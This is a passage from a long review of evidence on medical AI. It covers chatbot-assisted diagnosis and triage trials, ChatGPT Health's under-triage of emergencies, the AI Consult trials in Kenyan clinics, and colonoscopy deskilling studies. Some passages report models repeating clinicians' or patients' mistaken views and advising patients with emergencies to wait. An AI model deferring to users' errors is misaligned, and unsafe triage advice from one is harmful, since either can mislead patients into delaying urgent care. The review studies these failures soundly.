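On the project's web page, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming a condition, but it found no measurable difference in the more important choice of where to seek care. Even so, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

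### Where the right answers went missing

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario, but mentioned one in only about 69% of the conversations. The participants then named one in at most 34.5% of their answers. About 26 percentage points of the overall drop came from models not mentioning a relevant condition in the conversation, and at least another 34 came from participants not naming one after the model had mentioned it.

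To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message lacked information that the model needed to identify the condition. Participants mentioned further symptoms in only seven of those conversations. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the model's possible answers.

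People often know that their wording matters but not how to improve it. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of 15 chatbot users, one participant described being "in a loop of rephrasing". Three others checked terms against sources they trusted, or borrowed terms from them, to try to feel more confident in their wording before typing.

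The models also made mistakes. Two of Bean's participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, though Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The advice to the first person was still dangerous, because a stiff neck with a severe headache can also mean meningitis, and a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

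The larger loss came when participants failed to pick out the models' good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, barely better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

However, the scoring exaggerates this loss. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and wrong conditions carried no penalty, so participants who copied down every suggestion would have scored about 69%. The actual participants lost points by being selective, although a shorter list does not necessarily leave a patient worse off. The same rule also favours a model that lists many conditions when it answers alone.

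The choice of care does not have this problem, because everyone had to pick a single level. GPT-4o alone was right at least 20 percentage points more often than the people who used it, so they would have done much better by pasting in the whole scenario and following its answer. Llama 3's lead over its users was smaller and could be due to chance, so they might have gained much less by doing the same.

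Bean and colleagues also tested whether a language model could stand in for the participants by having GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the rates for human participants. Their results on individual scenarios also poorly predicted which ones people would find difficult. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed much of the difficulty that real people had.

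### When advice helped

Lay people change their minds when they get useful advice. In March 2024, Kopka and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 600 people in Germany, using 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Each participant read one case and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating the problem at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice and stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT's.

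Ada had got 19 of the 27 cases right in previous testing, so using it raised participants' accuracy about two-thirds of the way to the app's own. ChatGPT's advice did not help, and missing information cannot be the reason, because the researchers had pasted in the whole case and participants only read the reply. In the interviews, some people found the amount of information overwhelming, and contradictory recommendations made them more inclined to see a doctor.

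The accuracy of language models at that time also limited how much they could improve these decisions. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Language models were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and lay people in 47.3% to 62.4%, so some models were no more accurate than the people they would have advised.

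Both randomized trials used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them will also do better. A much larger Chinese trial, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, could help to answer this. It has 6,360 participants and compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, recording their first guess before they get any help. The trial is complete, but its results do not yet appear to be public.

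### Invented symptoms and real ones

Participants in the Oxford and German trials asked about invented symptoms, because researchers could not ethically leave people with a suspected brain haemorrhage to rely on a chatbot. Invented symptoms work well for comparing a chatbot with a search engine, since neither group has the pain or fear that real symptoms can cause.

Trials that use written cases are much less useful for predicting how often sick people would make a mistake. If a chatbot asks whether the pain spreads to the shoulder, a participant can only look for the answer in the text, but a patient can feel it. A patient also has more reason to keep asking questions. But a frightened person may describe the symptoms badly or refuse to believe an alarming answer, and calling an ambulance costs nothing in a survey. The error rates in these trials could therefore be too high or too low.

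Google researchers have run two large studies with people who had medical concerns of their own. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, recruited between June 2025 and April 2026, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version was ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, which let the user lead the conversation. The other four were designed to draw out more information, either with standard medical questions or through a longer conversation. On average, they were about 28% more accurate than ordinary Gemini. This supports the Oxford team's view that chatbots need to learn to interview patients, as doctors do.

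Breda and colleagues counted a SymptomAI answer as accurate if its five suggested diagnoses included the one the user later reported receiving from a clinician. Only 1,228 people reported a diagnosis, and they may have misremembered it. SymptomAI also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations, but those clinicians could not ask questions of their own. The researchers measured the accuracy of diagnoses, so their study cannot show whether the longer interviews led anyone to a better decision.

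Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, studied 802 US adults who used Gemini 2.5 Flash to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used a version given only brief instructions. The others used a version that followed a set procedure, asking about their situation, explaining what to expect and helping them choose questions for the doctor. Afterwards, 73.8% of those who got the set procedure felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the others, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%.

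This is a limited benefit for real patients. Because both groups used a chatbot, the study cannot show whether either was better off than people who prepared without one. Participants answered the survey after only 460 of the 866 conversations in the analysis, and those who found the chatbot useless may have been less likely to reply. Clinicians who read some of the conversations also preferred the full procedure, but their ratings of a conversation did not measurably correlate with the patient's, so how well prepared patients felt was a poor guide to the quality of their preparation.

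Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues that came closer to measuring what patients do. They looked at both the care people intended to seek after using an AI symptom checker and the care they got. The tool reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. Like Ada, it was built to assess symptoms, so a general chatbot may not have the same effects.

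### Advice on urgency

A chatbot can do the most immediate harm by telling someone with an emergency to wait. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those who used AI for health information, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of its advice, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Mount Sinai called it the first independent safety evaluation of the service in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). No patients or members of the public took part, so the results don't show what people would have done with the advice.

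AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test of ChatGPT Health on 60 vignettes written by clinicians. The researchers presented each vignette under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses, and three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was. ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies (under-triage) and care that was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases (over-triage).

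Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* quotes Ramaswamy as saying that ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. It did worse when the danger was less obvious. It said that care could wait 24 to 48 hours for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and for patients whose breathing was about to fail.

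The 52% failure rate may come from very few cases. *CARE-Bench* gives the figure as 51.6%, which would fit 33 wrong answers out of 64, the total from testing four vignettes under 16 conditions each. If so, the test identified emergencies that ChatGPT Health handled dangerously, but the service's failure rate for emergencies in general could be very different. OpenAI has since moved the service to newer models.

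When a vignette played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). Patients who think their chest pain is nothing serious will probably describe it that way, and the chatbot may then confirm their mistake, much as the models that Lopez and colleagues tested repeated doctors' mistaken views. This could be common, since participants in the Oxford trial tended to underestimate urgency whether or not they used a chatbot.

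Sometimes the explanation included a warning that the advice left out. In a case of early respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health described the danger but still told the patient to wait, according to DHInsights (2026). A doctor would probably notice the contradiction, but many patients would not, especially if they read only the recommendation.

Other researchers have tested models on the kind of incomplete accounts that patients give. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* reports that versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok were wrong 80% of the time when reasoning from limited information, but did well with more complete information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test with four conversations that each begin with a vague, misspelled and harmless-sounding message and reveal the danger only gradually. These tests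 resemble ordinary use more than complete vignettes do, but they too involved only models.

By contrast, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test based on 112 vignettes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the patients' messages and included everything relevant to the urgency of each case. This makes chatbots easier to compare, but it removes the step of deciding what to tell the chatbot, where many of the Oxford participants went wrong.

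The harm from bad advice depends on whether people follow it. Someone struggling to breathe may call an ambulance whatever the chatbot recommends, while someone with vague symptoms may be glad of a reason to stay at home. Over-triage could also fill clinics with people who do not need to be there. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that using a chatbot made people think their situation was more urgent, but they tested older models and did not test ChatGPT Health.

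## Studies in working clinics

Clinicians in a working clinic have to treat patients and keep records while other patients wait, and they can ignore the software. Much of the evidence from such clinics concerns AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, which runs 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe independently.

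Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a typical use. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow box then appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

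### Advice that comes after the decision

AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes one of five parts of the record: main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. A green tick means the model flagged no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears in a pop-up window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the record unchanged.

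Clinical officers at Penda write something down before AI Consult comments on it, so they should be less prone to anchoring than doctors who ask a chatbot for a diagnosis before forming their own. The protection is incomplete, because comments on the patient's history arrive before the officer has chosen a diagnosis or treatment. The model also receives the officer's own view, and Lopez and colleagues found that models tend to repeat what a clinician has told them.

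In the first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used it in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later, and tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. Any tool that gives advice only on request has this weakness, because people rarely ask about mistakes they don't suspect.

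Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which a clinician had requested the model's advice. In 62% of the visits, the clinician changed nothing after receiving it. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and the final record reflected that advice in 67 of them (58%). The researchers report that clinicians followed beneficial advice only 22% of the time, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice.

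That conclusion is probably too strong. The team re-examined the most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who never changed anything would count as following the harmful advice in such cases and ignoring good advice in others. Clinicians who never read the advice could therefore produce much of the same pattern.

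### Fewer errors in the notes

In January 2025, Penda introduced the version that runs in the background and gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits and compared those where the clinician had the tool with those where the clinician did not. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits.

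From March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those who didn't. That is one diagnostic error avoided in about 18 visits and one treatment error in about 14. These figures imply that the panel found a diagnostic error in roughly 29% of visits where GPT-4o had checked the notes, compared with 35% of visits without it, and a treatment error in roughly 49%, compared with 57%.

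The panel saw only the records, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician asks the right questions but does not write down the answers, a reviewer may see an error where the patient got good care. Better record-keeping may therefore explain some of the 32% fall in history-taking errors, but it is less likely to explain changes in what clinicians prescribed.

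AI Consult had little effect until Penda worked to get clinicians to use it. In February, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool also ran in the background for the comparison group, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, both groups left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, which suggests the alerts made almost no difference. Penda then made the software faster, appointed experienced users to coach colleagues, and sent clinicians their own rate of unresolved alerts and their rank among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. A clinic that installed the same software without these changes might see only the small effect measured in February.

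The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Most of the extra time came from visits in which the clinician repeatedly revised the record.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten worked for Penda. The random assignment and the blinded panel limit how much these interests could have affected the result, but a more independent test is still needed.

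### Did the clinicians learn?

In the group with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. It stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool warned them.

The researchers considered one other explanation, that a warning about the history leads to a better diagnosis and treatment later in the same visit. That can't be the full explanation, because first alerts about the history itself also became less common. But clinicians may also have learned what to put in a note to avoid alerts from GPT-4o. Penda had instructed it to raise a red alert when vital signs were missing, for example, so clinicians who adopted the good habit of recording them would get fewer alerts even if they were no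 better at diagnosis.

One clinician complained that prescribing an injection triggered a red alert even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. Clinicians can learn to avoid alerts like that too, but doing so may not help their patients. Korom and colleagues did not switch the tool off afterwards to see whether the clinicians still made fewer mistakes.

### Did the patients do better?

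A randomized trial funded by the Gates Foundation followed between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The 103 clinical officers, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without, enrolled 9,691 patients. The tool ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

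Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that they did not know which clinicians had used the tool, AI Consult. The odds that they agreed with the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, though, so the panel may partly have been rating GPT-4o's writing. The tool made little difference to decisions that the researchers could count. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever with the tool and 79% without it, and they were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure. With the tool, they spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents. The median visit lasted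 11 minutes in both groups.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or more specialised care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The university's announcement gives only the two percentages, which slightly favour working without AI Consult, while Michigan Public gives only the 23% decrease.

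Both figures are correct. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians, not patients, and the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
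| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it were at clinic A, where treatment fails more often with or without it. Adjusting for the clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients at the same clinic.

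The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison in the trial, but it is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, a very large effect to expect from a tool that gives advice. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

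Treatment failure is also an imperfect measure of good primary care, because many patients recover whatever the clinician does and some are happier with worse treatment. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. When a clinician rightly refuses an antibiotic, the patient may therefore be more likely to go elsewhere with the same complaint, and the trial could count some of those visits as failures.

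### A thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinicians' response to be clinically unjustified in 716 cases.

The trial's report does not define a justified response. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the sponsor's summary of the plan, mentions an expert review of the model's advice but not one of how clinicians responded to it. But a diagram in the published trial gives the number of alerts at each step, so readers can work out roughly what the panel was doing.

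| Clinician's response to the advice | Alerts | Advice rated safe and appropriate | Response judged justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 180 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 532 | 86 |
| Not followed | 232 | 206 | 18 |

The panel seems to have judged a response justified when the clinician followed safe advice in full, and unjustified in nearly every other case. Of the 716 responses judged unjustified, 701 came from clinicians who had followed only part of the advice or none of it. The judgement therefore mostly repeats the other two ratings, and adds little independent evidence that the clinicians reasoned badly.

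Under-reliance still appears to be the larger problem. Clinicians ignored 206 pieces of safe advice and fully followed only 15 pieces that the panel had not rated safe. The extent of the under-reliance depends on how we count the 532 pieces of safe advice that they partly followed. Clinicians accepted 20% of the safe advice if those count as rejections and 78% if they count as acceptances. An alert can contain several suggestions, and a clinician who corrects a dangerous dose but skips an optional test may have dealt with the main risk.

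Some of the refusals may also have been sensible. Njeri told Michigan Public that the recommendations are rarely wrong but help only about half the time. A clinician may know that the patient cannot afford a test, or may already have done the suggested examination without recording it. The panel had only the record and had to read the model's argument to rate it, so a well-written alert beside a hurried note could sway a reviewer as it could a user.

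Clinicians were also not very good at telling sound advice from doubtful advice. They followed, at least in part, 78% of the advice the panel rated safe and 68% of the advice it did not. When so much of the advice is safe, accepting more of both kinds would probably help, as with the strongest model in the worked example above.

Data on red alerts don't show what happens when AI Consult misses a mistake. In the 2025 study, the panel found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the final check of the treatment was green. A clinician who over-relies on the tool would most likely see the green tick and stop thinking about the case, but neither study measured whether this happened.

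### Reviewers who had met the patient

The Penda panels judged care from notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) also had physicians examine the patients. In early 2025, 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, saw 660 patients. They wrote a plan for each patient, received comments from a language model and could then revise the plan. A physician then saw and treated the same patient without knowing the health worker's plan. Later, the physician compared the two versions of the plan without being told which was which.

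The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. In 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and in only 0.9 percentage points fewer after the model's comments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often but included more useless tests. For example, the model prompted 27 extra tests for anaemia, and one came back positive.

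Other physicians, at a university and its teaching hospital, reviewed the plans for 59 of these patients on paper. They found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. For the same 59 patients, the physicians who had met them found a difference of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The physicians reviewing on paper valued the extra treatment that the model had recommended, while those on site may have doubted that it would work or that it mattered to someone who had come about something else. Either group could be right, but their disagreement is a reason for caution about the better notes at Penda, where nobody on the panels had met the patients.

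Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to sort the model's recommendations by whether they would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Just over half would have. The health workers followed 37% of those recommendations and 34% of the ones that would have moved the plan further away, so they barely filtered the advice. In one case, the model advised a health worker to make sure a malaria test was positive before giving treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

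If the advice in Kano was that mixed, following more of it would have done little good. At Penda, the panel considered 92% of the reviewed advice safe, so ignoring it looks like a mistake. But the two studies used very different standards, and advice that is safe and appropriate on paper can still differ from what a physician would do after examining the patient. Physicians in the room at Penda might have rated less of the advice as right and found clinicians justified in ignoring it more often. They might also have disagreed with each other, since a plan that differs from one physician's is not necessarily wrong.

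Incomplete notes explain only part of the problem in Kano. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. The health workers also knew that a physician would treat the patient, so they may have taken less care over the advice than if the patient had depended on it.

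### Drafted replies and chatbots before the visit

Some hospitals now have a language model, often GPT-4, draft replies to patients' messages for clinicians to edit, send or discard. Patients in many countries can message their doctors through an online portal, and *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that the COVID-19 pandemic drove a 157% increase in these messages, which has persisted.

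*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts published between 2023 and 2025, most of which used simulated or old messages. In the trials with live messages, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. The drafts were usually longer than the replies clinicians write themselves. Many clinicians felt that the drafts had made their work easier, but measured time savings were inconsistent, so users' satisfaction was a poor measure of the effect, as it was in Kano.

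The heavy editing is mildly reassuring, because it means that clinicians rarely sent a draft without looking at it. But researchers often measured editing by how much of the text changed, which does not distinguish correcting a dose from removing a polite phrase. A clinician can rewrite half a message and leave its one medical error in place. The low use of drafts is equally hard to interpret. Clinicians may have rejected good answers, or found that fixing a long draft took more time than writing two sentences themselves.

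Other hospitals have tried chatbots that question patients directly. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system, with patients who had urgent concerns at an academic primary care practice. AMIE took each patient's history by text chat and discussed possible diagnoses. In the study, AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the primary care doctors, even though it had no access to the patients' medical records.

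Similar quality does not show whether doctors decide better with AMIE's help. A doctor who reads AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before talking to the patient may anchor on it. The patient has also seen the list and may describe the symptoms differently with a diagnosis in mind.

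## Studies of skill loss and of learning

The most cited evidence that AI makes doctors less skilled comes from four colonoscopy clinics in Poland. The AI used there analyses the video from the endoscope and marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. It is not a language model, and it gives no advice or arguments. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how well doctors performed colonoscopies without the AI once they were used to having it.

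The clinics installed the software at the end of 2021 for a trial in which it ran on some days and not on others. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the installation, to give the doctors time to learn the system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the installation with those done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

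The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the software arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). On days with the AI, the rate was 25.3%, lower than before the software arrived, though that difference could be due to chance.

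A commentary in the same journal called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", according to a media release on Scimex. Other researchers doubt that the doctors lost any skill.

### Objections to the Polish result

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with the AI or without it. All 19 got it within a few weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered their detection rate. For instance, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free slots for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

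Budzyń and colleagues reply that the differences they could measure explain little of the fall in detection. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and statistical adjustment barely changed the result. Detection fell whatever the reason for referral. The researchers also kept the period short so that the doctors' skills would have little time to change for other reasons. But the records lacked a reason for 37% of the colonoscopies. The later patients' median age was also three years lower, and the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those over 60.

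On days with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which fits two explanations. The doctors may have become worse at searching, with the AI making up half of the loss. Or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would explain why the rates with and without the AI were both low. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation. In 20 randomized trials, this kind of AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 points, and their explanation leads them to suspect that some of the gain came from comparing it with doctors whom the AI had already made less careful.

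The fall also varied a lot between clinics. Detection fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two with the highest starting rates, but the study's counts imply falls of only 3.8 and 0.8 points at the other two. The rate for the five female doctors fell by 15.1 points from 37.5%, while the rate for the 14 men fell by 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average anyway. This can explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others, but it explains the overall fall poorly, because rates at the clinics that started low should then have risen.

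*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises another objection, that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as before (0.062 per colonoscopy in the first period and 0.063 in the second). This is reassuring for patients, but these growths are rare, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half. Advanced adenomas are also usually large, so a less attentive doctor would probably miss smaller adenomas first. The paper adds that the total number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not decline significantly. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

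Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. The doctors alternated between days with and without the AI, and may have carried a habit of waiting for the software's marks into the days without it. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when such software was on. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, describe a less worrying possibility they call skill reallocation, in which doctors practise less of what the tool does well and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

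### Attempts to repeat it

The closest attempt so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates in the table are comparable only within a row.

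| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group measurably lost or gained skill. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds at the start (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one.

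Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors alternated between days with the AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so a bad habit could have shown up in the Polish doctors but worn off in the Norwegians. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which are the easiest to miss. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and some disliked its sound signal. If they paid little attention to the software, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

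The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. They had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, and about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last. If doctors at that stage normally keep improving, a flat result could mean that the AI kept them from improving. But other research suggests that detection rates level off early in training, in which case a flat result would be expected. The study had no comparison group of trainees who never used the AI, which could have settled the question. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

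*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a larger Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving when they worked without the AI, and weaker ones stayed the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, calls this a reassuring signal but notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also wrongly says the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all the doctors in that study were experienced. The Japanese doctors gained three years of practice during their study, and that alone could have made them better.

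In the same data, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the colonoscopies without AI as in those with it. A letter about these results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. That would be a harm from using the AI during the procedure, not a loss of skill from past use. The Japanese team matched the patients but did not randomize them, so the groups may still have differed.

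Sánchez's review counts only the Polish study as direct evidence on unaided skill after AI use, which makes the case for deskilling look more one-sided than it is. The Polish study found a loss of skill, but the Norwegian and Japanese studies did not.

### Medical students who studied with a language model

Polyp detectors take over part of a visual search. A language model can take over the reasoning too, so a student who uses one may skip more of the work that builds skill. The model can also answer students' questions, quiz them and correct their mistakes at any hour, which few teachers can do.

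In *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*, Kalam, Masoud and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 33 first-year students at Georgetown University to answer ten multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT-4.0, with Google and other online sources, or with their lecture notes and textbooks. A week later, the students answered the same questions without help.

| Source used in the first quiz | First quiz, with help | Same quiz a week later, without help |
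| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Other online sources | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Course materials | 6.6 | 4.4 |

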